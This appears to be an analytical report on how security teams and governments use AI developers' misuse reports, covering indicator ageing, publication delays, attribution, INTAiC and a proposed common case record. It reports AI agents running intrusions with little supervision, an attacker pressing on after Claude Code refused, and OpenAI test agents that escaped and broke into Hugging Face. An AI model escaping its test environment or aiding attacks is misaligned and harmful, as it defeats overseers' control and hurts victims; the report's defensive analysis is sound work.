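The security researcher David Bianco ranks clues by how much trouble blocking them causes attackers, and calls the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) gives rough estimates of how long attackers need to change them. An attacker can change a file's fingerprint in under an hour by rebuilding the program, and can replace an internet address in a day or two by renting another server. Changing how the whole operation behaves can take months.

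GTG-20006's agents automated the easy end of this scale by rebuilding malware once a security product detected it. Rebuilding a file was already quick, so defenders lose little when fingerprints stop working. They probably lose more when signatures that recognise a pattern inside a program stop working, because a programmer used to have to find the pattern and write around it. Some of the group's malware also stopped the victim's computer from receiving security updates, so a new signature might never reach it.

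A rebuilt program still has to contact its operators, survive a restart and read the passwords stored in the browser. A rule that detects those actions can catch versions nobody has seen before. It won't work forever, since ChocoShell already included a way around one of Microsoft's behavioural detections.

Measurements from one company complicate this ranking. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) studied indicators at a company with more than 300,000 employees, using data from 2018 to 2020. Of about 14 million indicators, only 5,789, or roughly one in 2,400, ever matched anything in its records. For most types, around 70% of the indicators that matched did so soon after their creation, and the rest first matched at times spread over more than a year.

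File fingerprints also stayed relevant for longer than internet addresses. This is consistent with Bianco's pyramid, which ranks indicators by how hard they are for attackers to replace, not by how long they stay relevant. An attacker can abandon a file within an hour, but the fingerprint will always identify that file, and old copies keep turning up. An address can pass to an innocent customer, which makes later matches misleading. The drone company should therefore remove old addresses from its blocklist sooner than old fingerprints.

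Dropping indicators saves money and attention, because somebody has to investigate the alarms. Tostes and colleagues calculated that monitoring email-related indicators for 38 days would have caught 90% of the sightings, with 95% less monitoring than the 724 days needed to catch them all. Their best period depends on how much a missed sighting costs compared with monitoring one indicator for a day. If it costs 10,000 times as much, the company should keep indicators for 248 days. If it costs less than 2,152 times as much, monitoring isn't worth paying for.

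In *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018) built this kind of ageing into MISP, a free platform for sharing threat data, by giving each indicator a score that declines over time. Some sources keep old entries. In *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024) cite a survey in which 46% of respondents were unhappy that expired indicators stayed on their lists.

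### When the list arrives too late

Microsoft dated each of its 12 CaptiveCrunch indicators, so we can estimate how stale the list was. On the day of publication, the newest was eight days old, the oldest was 154 days old, and half were at least four weeks old. These dates show when Microsoft first saw each indicator but not when the attackers stopped using it, so the table below gives estimates for several assumed lifetimes. It also shows how many indicators would still have been in use if Microsoft had waited until 10 September, the day Anthropic published.

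| If attackers used each indicator for | Still in use on 31 July | Still in use on 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 31 days | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 60 days | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 90 days | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

If the attackers stopped using each one after two weeks, ten of the 12 were out of use before anyone could read about them. At least one address lasted much longer. Microsoft first saw it in February, and the attackers also used it in the hotel campaign, which began in early May. The group rebuilds its malware automatically, but it evidently doesn't replace everything else as quickly.

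A company that has kept its logs can use expired indicators to find an old attack, even though they are no use for blocking a new one. Suppose the drone company keeps its logs for 90 days. On 31 July it could search back to 2 May and cover nearly the whole hotel campaign. On 10 September it could search back only to 12 June, so it would miss a salesperson's laptop that the attackers had infected in May. Publication delays therefore make a list less useful even to teams that only want to find past attacks.

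The ready-made searches have a similar limit. One checks the previous 30 days for contact with a server that Microsoft first saw on 1 July, 30 days before publication. A team that ran it unchanged on 10 September would have searched only from 11 August and missed any contact in July.

Sometimes the list itself is incomplete at first. Attackers began to exploit a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program, on 27 May 2023, and the flaw's public listing appeared about a week later. Kodituwakku and colleagues checked 16 sources of threat data and found that the first addresses linked to the flaw appeared 30 days after the listing. The first batch contained 44% of the 149 addresses that these sources eventually published, so a team that searched only for that batch would have looked for fewer than half. Five days later, the sources had published 98% of them.

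Advice about settings stays useful much longer than lists of addresses. Even if the drone company had read Microsoft's report in September and found that none of the addresses were still in use, it could still have protected its staff by requiring the VPN and blocking the risky sign-in method.

### Does it matter that the attacker used AI?

Defenders have to stop the same techniques whoever or whatever carries them out, and none of Anthropic's September cases depended on an entirely novel technique.

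The argument mostly holds for detection. A rule that catches a program reading the browser's passwords works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the program. The argument also holds for deciding what to patch, since the same update fixes the flaw either way. But AI can change how soon the company needs to install the update. In Google's exploit_agent case, for example, attackers turned newly published fixes into attacks.

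The argument is much weaker for response time. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud in roughly three hours. Suppose the drone company's two security people work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, and a break-in is equally likely to begin at any time of the week. A three-hour break-in has about a two in three chance of starting and finishing while both are off duty. In a normal week, a three-day break-in would always overlap with their working hours, because their longest break is the 64-hour weekend.

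A report that gave only the timings would still be useful to the team, but knowing what made the three hours possible helps it judge whether the case is exceptional. If three unusually gifted hackers were responsible, the company might never face anyone like them, whereas if the speed came from a model and a public attack framework, many other criminals can buy or download the same help.

Cheaper attacks also put small companies at greater risk. The drone company can't hire enough people to watch its systems every night, so it might pay an outside firm or let software lock suspicious accounts automatically. ReliaQuest, which sells automatic responses, claims they can cut the time to contain an attack from hours to minutes. But the software will occasionally lock out a salesperson who really is signing in from a hotel in Riyadh.

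AI can also do some of the defenders' work, but not all of it yet. Vasan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on evidence from malware and replayed attacks. The models were better than fixed rules at separating malicious traces from ordinary activity, but they recovered only a fraction of the indicators, so an analyst still had to review their work.

The objection fails most clearly for AI keys and accounts. After a break-in, a team that doesn't know about AI's role will probably change staff passwords and cloud credentials but may overlook the key that connects the company's chatbot to a model. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole that kind of key too. Anthropic advises companies to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their main systems, and to buy AI access only through authorised sellers.

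Replacing a stolen AI key may not be enough. Anthropic found criminals who posed as discount AI sellers and gave customers a fake version of a coding tool. The software stole any AI credentials it found, including new ones issued after a reset. The security team has to clean the computer before issuing another key, but would have little reason to suspect the coding tool unless a report had described this trick.

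### Do teams act on reports like these?

A short search in December 2026 found no survey or experiment on whether security teams act on AI developers' threat reports. The closest evidence is about threat intelligence in general.

SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) summarises a survey of 401 security professionals, including 67 heads of security. Almost all of the heads of security valued threat intelligence, but only 26% said it drove their decisions. Their top priorities for the coming year were information about flaws that attackers are exploiting (79%) and about specific attackers' methods (77%). This suggests a list of indicators alone wouldn't satisfy many of them.

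The same survey helps explain why good information might go unused. Most dedicated threat intelligence teams have fewer than four full-time staff, and 44% of respondents named lack of time as a main barrier. Almost half the programmes (49%) don't systematically collect feedback on whether their work is effective, so many teams couldn't tell a publisher which details had helped.

Security teams seem to use threat intelligence more in daily operations than in spending decisions. Dataminr, which sells threat intelligence, cites a separate SANS survey in which 80% of security operations centres used it in their operations and 26% used it to inform budgets. This is consistent with the fact that an analyst can search for a domain quickly, while paying for night cover needs a manager's approval. All these figures are self-reported, though, and may overstate use.

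Teams also have little basis for choosing what to read. *A different cup of TI* compared two leading commercial providers and found that their indicators for the same 22 attackers overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average, so a team that reads one provider's list misses most of the other's. *Commercial threat intelligence*, a post about the same research, reports that 14 professionals who used paid sources chose them mostly by rules of thumb.

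A simple experiment could test how AI developers' reports affect what defenders do. Researchers could give one group of security teams Microsoft's account of CaptiveCrunch and another group both Microsoft's and Anthropic's. A month later, they could check which teams had blocked the sign-in method, arranged night cover or replaced their AI keys.

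## What governments can and cannot conclude from the reports

A security team can block a risky sign-in method based on limited evidence from a report, because the team can undo the block the next day. Governments use the same reports for decisions that are harder to reverse, such as accusing another country of an attack. Some governments can use their own intelligence to supply what the reports leave out, but many can't.

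| Decision | Evidence it needs | What company reports supply |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the public | a current threat, and something people can do about it | usually enough |
| Attribute an attack jointly | evidence that each ally can check, and agreement on which group it is | useful leads, seldom the full evidence |
| Impose sanctions | named people or organisations, and proof that survives a legal challenge | rarely enough |
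| Restrict a model | how much harm this would prevent, and what defenders would lose | examples of misuse, but little on either question |
| Help victims abroad | who they are, what they lost and whether the attacker is still inside | industries and regions, seldom names |

### Warning people and naming the attacker

A public warning needs the least evidence, because a mistake does little harm if the advice is sensible anyway. Microsoft's July report on hotel Wi-Fi gave any government enough evidence to tell its officials to use a VPN when they travel. The main risk is that people will stop reading warnings that only repeat what they already know.

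Joint attribution is harder. In the hotel case, ReliaQuest and Microsoft pointed to different Russian intelligence services. The difference hardly mattered to the Polish drone company, but governments accusing Russia together would have to agree on which service to name. If they named the wrong one, Russia would have an easy way to discredit the whole accusation.

Early accounts of an attack can be wrong about who or what carried it out. The break-in at Hugging Face was the work of OpenAI test agents that had escaped, which OpenAI revealed five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, an automatic transcript of a roundtable in July 2026, records Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, citing the break-in as a sign that malicious attackers were using AI agents. A government that had blamed a foreign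 spy service before OpenAI's disclosure would have accused the wrong party.

AI can also remove the clues that analysts rely on to identify attackers. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, points out that AI makes different programmers' code look alike, removes language mistakes and varies a group's apparent working hours. If governments can't link intrusions to particular groups, their indictments, sanctions and diplomatic protests become weaker. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, also expects analysis to get harder because criminals, hacktivists and state groups increasingly use similar tools.

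When attackers use a commercial AI model, its developer may keep their instructions, which can serve as evidence. Anthropic identified two operators of GTG-10007 as students in Hunan. Governments may therefore depend more on AI developers for evidence and find less of it on victims' computers.

### Punishing people and restricting models

A government has to name the people or organizations it sanctions, and those on the EU's sanctions lists can challenge the decision in court. Even a good company report can fall far short of supporting such a decision, as the Hunan case shows. Anthropic described what the students did, but not who, if anyone, directed them. A government could perhaps act against the students, but it would need other evidence to act against a Chinese agency or company. It would also want the original account records, because a published summary is only the developer's description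 of them.

A government deciding whether to restrict a model faces the uplift problem again, because it needs to know what attackers would do without the model. Pablo Rice of the Paris Peace Forum told the UN roundtable that governments and companies often cite misuse to justify limiting access to frontier models. But none of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean that the safeguards worked, that attackers didn't need those models, or that Anthropic missed some cases.

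Tests of what models can do provide the stronger argument for restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that a model had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and newer models have since surpassed that result. The Paris Peace Forum cautions that the network had no live defenders, so the result applies to weakly defended systems. A government considering a restriction needs both these tests, which show what an attacker could do, and misuse reports, which show what some attackers did.

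At the roundtable, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face disputed part of the case for restrictions. He said others had reproduced Mythos' main findings on software flaws with models small enough to run on a phone. If he is right, restricting Mythos would do little to stop attackers from finding such flaws, though it could do a lot if the small models needed much more human help. Hugging Face hosts open models and Anthropic sells closed ones, so a government would want someone else to compare Mythos with the small models.

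Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in at the company, it couldn't use commercial models for the analysis because of their safeguards, so it used open models. Jernite said this was faster and cheaper and kept the company's secrets on its own systems. Misuse reports don't record this kind of harm because they describe attackers.

A restriction in one country can affect others. Euronews' *AI cyber threat 'months, not years' away, intelligence agencies warn* (2026) reported that the warning followed an American decision to lock down Anthropic's models. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, told the roundtable that someone else's decision can switch off an AI system from one hour to the next. She was arguing for international cooperation, but her point also applies to any country that runs its cyber defence on a foreign model.

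### Helping victims in other countries

Anthropic identified one victim of the Russian group GTG-20006 only as "a North African government authority". Officials in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya and Egypt cannot tell from this description whether the victim was one of their own agencies. Leaving out the name protects the victim, and Anthropic may have warned it privately. But another government that wanted to help would first have to find out which country was attacked.

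Numbers of known victims can also mislead donors. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, discusses its regional assessments in the Paris Peace Forum's white paper. In Africa, it singles out digital sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images. Many cases never reach the police because of stigma and a shortage of investigators. A country with few recorded cases may therefore need more help than one with many.

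### Which claims the evidence supports

According to the Paris Peace Forum, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an independent expert assessment backed by many governments, treats the lack of evidence as a central policy problem. It remains hard to measure how well AI misuse works, how much capability AI adds and what harm results. Policymakers can either act on incomplete information or wait for data that may take years to arrive.

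In spring 2026, CSIS tried to separate the supported claims from the speculative ones. Later cases have changed one of its conclusions.

| Claim | CSIS in spring 2026 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper | supported | Anthropic's September cases agree |
| AI has changed attackers' basic techniques | not supported | none of Anthropic's September cases depended on an entirely novel technique |
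| AI produces new malware and attacks on unknown flaws at scale | a few outliers | Google reported one such attack in May, which doesn't establish scale |
| AI runs attacks autonomously | "largely aspirational" | attackers have done it, but nobody knows how often |

On the last claim, CSIS's best example was a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. One capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers and improve attack code quickly, but directed every stage. A live attack began only 40 minutes after Claude Code's first refusal. Since then, Anthropic has described AI agents that worked for hours or days with little supervision, and Google has described exploit_agent. CSIS's advice that policymakers not plan around speculative worst cases was reasonable at the time, but it is out of date for autonomous attacks, which are no longer speculative.

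CSIS's advice to strengthen ordinary defences has held up better, as has its point about who gains most from AI. It cites CrowdStrike's assessment that moderately resourced groups benefit more than elite spies or beginners. Elite spies already had the skills, and beginners often can't tell when a model's code is wrong. A government that watches only the most advanced foreign agencies could miss the groups that AI helps most.

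Even CSIS sometimes confuses an attacker's success with AI's contribution. It presents North Korea's remote-worker scheme, in which operatives use AI to get and keep jobs at Western companies, as the most thorough example of AI use. It then cites about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 to illustrate these operations' success. That total doesn't show how much North Korea would have made without AI.

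### Official warnings and the evidence behind them

Government agencies issued several prominent warnings between June and December 2026. The first came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| Date | Who issued it | Main claim | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | Five Eyes cyber agencies | AI will transform hacking within months | no cases, figures or sources |
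| 10 November | ENISA | the threat to the EU is "substantial" | a review of 2025 and 2026, not limited to AI |
| 24 November | UK National Cyber Security Centre | "a marked rise" in attacks with AI agents since September | the agency's observations of attackers |
| 5 December | FBI | AI-enabled campaigns are targeting critical infrastructure worldwide | activity since at least October |

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, is mainly a forecast. CyberScoop noted that the agencies cited no classified sources for it, and outsiders can't tell whether they have any. The agencies recommended faster security updates, fewer systems exposed to the internet and tighter control over who can reach the important ones, and they acknowledged that none of this was new. A company that followed the advice would be safer even if the forecast is wrong. But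 the statement would be a poor basis for restricting an AI model, because that decision depends on whether the forecast is right.

ENISA published two reports that are easy to confuse. Its September report covers incidents in 2025. Attacks that flood a website with traffic made up 51.3% of recorded activity, and 57.3% had an ideological motive. These figures don't measure how many attackers used AI, but ENISA observed that criminals, state groups and propagandists continued to adopt it.

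The November report assesses the state of cybersecurity across the EU. A "substantial" threat level means, among other things, that serious disruption is a realistic possibility for essential organisations, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026). The level could therefore rise because of a war or a new software flaw, without any change in AI. ENISA's index of countries' preparedness averaged 71.53 out of 100, but it doesn't measure how dangerous attackers are.

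Press coverage made the AI part more prominent, and Euronews put it in the headline of *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, wrote more mildly that AI refines existing methods such as phishing and speeds up the search for software flaws. The threat level also changed in translation, becoming "high" in the Turkish news agency report *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı* (Anadolu Ajansı). Officials who relied on the press could form quite different impressions of the same report.

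The British and American warnings are about attacks that had already happened. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. AI developers have the least complete view of these attackers, so the British agency's observations provide information that company reports often lack. The agency also said that the attacks weren't novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Hakmeh's *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* (2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, similarly argued that most attacks still exploit old weaknesses.

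Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the campaigns against critical infrastructure began no later than October. This fits the British account of a rise since September. But the two agencies may have seen some of the same attacks, or started to look harder after Anthropic's September report. "A marked rise" also isn't a rate, so nobody can tell from it whether Britain's problem is growing faster than America's.

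### How inconsistent reports get in the way of coordination

Some of the harm to international coordination is well documented, while other effects are only likely.

| Effect | Status |
|---|---|
| Several names for one group | documented |
| Governments counting one group twice, or delaying a joint accusation over names | plausible |
| Difficulty comparing AI's role in crime across countries | documented |
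| Aid going to countries that record AI use best, not those that suffer most | plausible |
| Unequal access to frontier models and expertise | documented |
| Later warnings for countries without a major AI company | plausible |
| Reliance on companies for most of the evidence | documented |
| Rules that favour the companies that explained the problem | plausible |

Double counting can hide even the direction of a trend. Suppose three companies each count the groups they have caught, without matching their names:

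| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 15 | 10 | 20 to 45 |
| Second year | 24 | 18 | 12 | 24 to 54 |

The total number of groups is lowest if the largest list includes every group on the other two, and highest if the lists don't overlap. Every company reports a 20% rise, but the true number of groups could have fallen by 47% or risen by 170%, because the overlap may also have changed. It probably wouldn't change that much in a year, but a government can't check without matching the names across the lists. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have begun matching theirs, but Anthropic's September report didn't link most of the hacking groups it described to widely used names.

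AI is often only one part of a larger criminal scheme, and INTERPOL finds that this makes it hard to compare trends across countries, measure what AI added and decide which kind of cooperation would help most. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 online frauds, and criminals used AI in 600 of the frauds in each country. Police in one country search suspects' phones for chatbot conversations and record 300 cases of AI use. Police in the other record AI use only when a suspect admits it, and they record 60. The first country appears to have five times as many AI-enabled frauds, although both have the same number. INTERPOL wants common terms, structured reporting and trusted channels that protect investigations and personal data.

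Access is unequal even among rich countries. The Council of the EU has noted that companies develop frontier cyber capabilities mainly outside the Union. At the UN roundtable, Rice said most states may have felt left out of a debate about transatlantic relations and a race between the most advanced powers. Officials in a country with no AI company can still read a public report, but they are less likely to know whom to contact about it. That could delay a warning, though no one at the roundtable gave an example.

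One speaker said that civil society groups are good at collecting evidence on the ground, but they collect it in whatever form it arrives, so nobody can easily combine it. The speaker suggested that the UN's scientific panel on AI could help standardise the data. Giacomo Persi Paoli, of the UN's disarmament research institute, doubted that formal meetings could do enough, because the UN's new forum on digital security meets for only ten days a year. He urged governments to gather outside expertise at home and bring it to the negotiations.

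Dependence on companies is a problem for the United States too. CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* describes concerns that federal agencies rely too heavily on AI companies to explain the technology and its possible threats. Governments have to listen to the companies because they know their models best. But a developer has a commercial interest in whether a government sees its model as dangerous, useful for defence, or both. An official with no independent expert to consult would struggle to notice if a company's explanation left out something inconvenient.

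### The Paris Peace Forum's attempt at a shared picture

In July 2026, the Paris Peace Forum launched the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) to combine this scattered evidence. Its listed members include Microsoft, Orange Cyberdefense, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which security companies share threat data. Contributors to its first white paper included INTERPOL, Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Frontier Model Forum and the French foreign ministry, though contributing doesn't make them members. The list of contributors doesn't name Anthropic or OpenAI separately, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and it includes no Chinese developers.

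The white paper proposes five kinds of data:

| Kind of data | Example | What it could help a government judge |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse records from models | how often users try to defeat safeguards | what attackers are trying to do |
| Behaviour seen during attacks | how quickly and how often automated phishing succeeds | how much AI helps them |
| Forecasts about software flaws | the time between a fix and the first attack on the flaw | which updates are most urgent |
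| Underground markets | prices of stolen access and malicious models | how fast capabilities reach ordinary criminals |
| Effects on each sector | anonymous incident data from hospitals and local governments | who suffers the most harm |

Data on prices and harm would add the most to AI developers' existing reports. A falling price for stolen access, for example, could show that attacks are getting cheaper even if no developer catches the buyers. Data on harm would let a government notice that attacks are hurting hospitals more, whether or not anyone can prove that AI was responsible. Data on success rates seems less useful, because a high rate doesn't show what the same attacker would have achieved without AI.

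INTAiC periodically combines threat data that its partners have published or choose to share, but the partners don't exchange data live. Each partner keeps control of its own data, so a company can take part without giving rivals its customers' records. This probably makes it easier to attract partners. But because partners choose what to contribute, the combined data reflects their decisions about which cases to report, and combining several skewed samples doesn't necessarily produce a representative one.

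A yearly summary may also become outdated quickly. The Paris Peace Forum cites an estimate from early 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold in a year. CyberScoop reported that INTAiC also aims to create a quick-response coalition of governments and businesses, which would need information much faster than a yearly summary could provide it.

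INTAiC has a separate project to reduce governments' dependence on AI companies by supporting independent experts who can assess frontier models. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber Capable AI* draws on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries and examines why such experts struggle to anticipate risks early enough for governments to act. Independent testers could settle disputes like the one over small models and Mythos if developers give them access.

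The main product was to be an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, due at the Forum's meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 November 2026. It was meant to assess how well AI misuse works, how much capability it adds and what harm it causes, the same three questions the International AI Safety Report found hard to answer. Searches in early December found neither the index nor any account of its findings, so it is unclear whether the Forum released it.

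Talks in Paris in November produced a commitment to improve the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. Alerts are needed more urgently than an index, because a government whose tax office has been hacked can't wait for the next annual edition. They would help most if they also reached countries without an AI company, which have the fewest other ways to learn about incidents.

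## What a common report would contain

Companies' reports are much easier to combine if they cover the same questions. Otherwise, a government with three reports on one attack may learn the techniques from the first, the victims' industries from the second and the model's name from the third, and still not know that all three describe the same attack. A common report would set the questions every company answers, and each company could still write its own account around the answers.

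### Twelve fields and who needs them

The record describes a single operation, while the scoring checklist rates a whole publication. The record should include a field only if some reader would act on the answer.

| Field | What the company fills in | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | a number that stays the same when the company corrects the record | anyone counting cases, who might otherwise count a correction as a second case |
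| Who found it | the developer, a cloud provider, a security company or the victim, and from which records | an analyst judging what the finder could see |
| Dates | first activity and discovery | a security team deciding how far back to search |
| Attacker | the company's label, other names, and its confidence with reasons | a government that may accuse someone |
| Model and access route | the model's version, and whether the attacker used an app, a cloud service or a stolen key | the company that holds the prompts or controls the account |
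| Model's role | one of four levels for each step | a policymaker comparing cases |
| Evidence for the role | conversations, style of the code, or only the attacker's word | a sceptical reader |
| Techniques | ATT&CK identifiers and the catalogue's version | a security team writing detections |
| Indicators | each one with its dates of use | a security team searching its logs |
| Targets and results | how many the attacker tried, how many it breached, and the harm | possible victims, and governments deciding whom to help |
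| Warnings | kinds of recipient, with dates | an official checking how quickly victims heard |
| Other gaps | anything else that the company withheld, and why | every reader |

The model's role needs the most care, because one label for a whole attack hides who did what. The company would choose a level for each step:

- **Advised:** the model answered questions and a person did the work.
- **Produced:** the model wrote code or text that a person then used.
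- **Executed:** the model carried out a step that a person had chosen.
- **Decided:** the model chose the step itself.

Companies divide attacks into steps differently, which is one reason Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent was hard to interpret. They could avoid this problem by all using ATT&CK's tactics as the steps. Anyone combining cases could then count those in which a model decided how to move through a victim's network. INTAiC could do this too if it settles on a shared vocabulary.

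A company that doesn't give an answer for a field would write "unknown" if it looked and couldn't tell, "not checked" if it didn't look, and "withheld", with a reason, if it knows but won't publish the answer.

Case records don't show how many operations a company left out, so each publication would open with three more entries: how many operations the company found in the period, how many it is publishing, and how it chose which ones to publish.

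### One record, three releases

Suppose the developer in the water company case noticed the attack on 5 October 2026. It sent what it had to the authorities that day and to defenders the next day, and published a report on 12 October. The table shows the three releases as of 12 October. Each restricted release also includes everything in the public column, and a dash means that there was nothing to add.

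| Field | Public | Added for defenders | Added for authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 2026-017, version 1 | – | – |
| Who found it | the model's developer, from its own records | – | – |
| Dates | began 3 October, noticed 5 October | login times | login times |
| Attacker | unknown, no match with a named group | – | payment records and phone number |
| Model and access route | the developer's coding agent, on a paid account; second model withheld until its developer has checked | – | – |
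| Model's role | signing in: executed; exploring the network: decided; writing the malware: unknown | – | – |
| Evidence for the role | conversations and tool logs; for the malware, only the attacker's remark | short extracts without passwords | full conversations, on a legal request |
| Techniques | valid accounts (T1078), ATT&CK version 19 | a detection rule for the logins | – |
| Indicators | malware fingerprint; server address withheld until 19 October while the cloud provider copies the disk | server address; the malware itself, for security companies | server address |
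| Targets and results | one water company breached, 12 other utilities on a target list; stolen data: unknown | – | names of all 13 |
| Warnings | water company and cloud provider on 5 October, the 12 utilities by 7 October | – | which utilities haven't replied |
| Other gaps | administrator's password withheld, because only the water company needs it | – | – |

Entries marked "unknown" are useful too. A customer of the water company who reads "stolen data: unknown" learns that the developer can't rule out a theft. If the report didn't mention stolen data, the customer might assume the attacker took none.

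On 19 October the developer would issue version 2 with the server address. If the rival developer later found that its model hadn't written the malware, the correction would go into version 3 under the same case number.

### What existing formats can carry

Security teams already have formats for most of this. The Traffic Light Protocol, which an association of incident response teams called FIRST maintains, is a set of labels for how far a recipient may pass information on:

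| Label | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| CLEAR | anyone |
| GREEN | the recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| AMBER | the recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know |
| AMBER+STRICT | the recipient's organisation only, if they need to know |
| RED | only the individuals who receive it |

The public release would be CLEAR. AMBER suits the defenders' release, because a security company could use it to protect its clients. AMBER+STRICT is more practical than RED for the authorities' release, because a police officer who received a RED file couldn't show it to a colleague. The labels depend on trust, as nothing technical stops a recipient from ignoring them. The labels also don't include a reason for the restriction or a date when it ends, so the record has to include both.

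STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for exchanging threat data between computers. A STIX file describes an attack as a set of objects and the links between them. In the water company's file, a link would connect an object for the malware to an object for the server. An ATT&CK technique is recorded as an "attack pattern", according to ServiceNow's *Understand the MITRE to STIX data model* (2026). Each object can also carry a Traffic Light label, so the developer could keep one master file and remove the restricted parts before publishing.

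STIX has no good category for the attacker's AI model. It separates malware, which is written to do harm, from tools, which are legitimate programs that an intruder misused. A model would count as a tool, like a remote-desktop program. The file would record that the attacker "uses" the model, whether the model corrected the spelling in an email or ran the whole break-in.

Companies could add the missing fields to STIX as an extension. OASIS, the standards body that maintains it, requires a formal definition for every extension, and its technical committee decides which ones enter the shared repository. AI companies would have to agree on one extension, because if each wrote its own, their reports would be as hard to combine as they are now.

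ATT&CK has changed since Guru and colleagues listed the AI behaviours missing from version 18. Version 19, released in April 2026, added MITRE ATT&CK's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), an entry for attackers who research their targets with a chatbot. The entry lists the groups APT42 and Kimsuky as examples. According to the entry, targets can't see much of this activity. Reports from AI developers are therefore an especially important source for such entries. Version 19 also added a technique for generating written and audio-visual content with AI, according to the security blog Hermes Codex.

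Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK followed on 13 October. Its release notes, *Updates* (2026), list new "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and an entry for the AI-assisted break-in at Mexican government agencies. The new techniques may fill some of the gaps that Guru and colleagues found. But the record would still need a field for the model's role, because T1078 covers any use of a valid account, whether a person or an AI agent chose to sign in with it.

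The record also needs the catalogue's version number, because the categories change. Version 19 split defence evasion into two tactics, stealth and defence impairment. Anyone who repeats Guru and colleagues' study with version 20 will have to recombine the two tactics before comparing results.

MITRE's other catalogue, ATLAS, mostly covers attacks on AI systems. In the July data from MITRE ATLAS (2026), "initial access" means getting into an AI system. Most of the catalogue wouldn't apply to an attack on a water company's network, though the entry on deploying an AI agent might. ATLAS would be more useful if the attacker had tricked the developer's model into helping, because that is an attack on the model.

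Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a move to monthly releases. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label showing whether attackers have used each technique or it has only worked in research. The record could similarly label each claim about the model as observed in logs, inferred by an analyst or asserted by the attacker.

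### What to borrow from FLARE-AI

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reporting flaws in AI models, which addresses some of the design problems a common report would face. To design it, the researchers compared 12 existing reporting forms and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the person accessed it, although developers said they needed those details to fix a problem. Anyone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to complete a different form for each company, because recipients rarely passed reports on.

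FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the system refers the user to the proper authorities and doesn't take the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Users must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The system then creates a file that other software can read and, if the user wants, sends it to developers, security agencies and databases without keeping a copy.

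Like FLARE-AI, a misuse record could have a short set of required questions, then follow-up questions, and could be sent to many recipients in a single submission. It could also offer an "unknown" option, which FLARE-AI's early testers complained was missing from some questions.

A flaw report and a misuse report describe different things. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on an AI system's safety, security or undesirable effects. A flaw can exist before anyone exploits it, and the developer may be able to fix it. Misuse occurs only when someone does something harmful, and it may not involve any flaw that the developer could fix.

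Reports of flaws and reports of misuse also usually go in opposite directions. An outsider reports a flaw to the developer, who needs instructions for reproducing it. In a misuse case, the developer informs outsiders and must above all keep instructions for reproducing the attack from the public.

FLARE-AI accepts incident reports, so it overlaps with the misuse record. If the water company's attacker had found a way around the model's safeguards, the developer could send that method to other developers as a flaw report and put the report's reference number in the misuse record. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

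### Can a language model fill it in?

Language models could save analysts some work. Vasan and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on threat intelligence, but only 16 dealt with producing and sharing it, so they also surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations. Seventeen had difficulty keeping sensitive information out of what they shared, and only three used language models as a main way to analyse logs.

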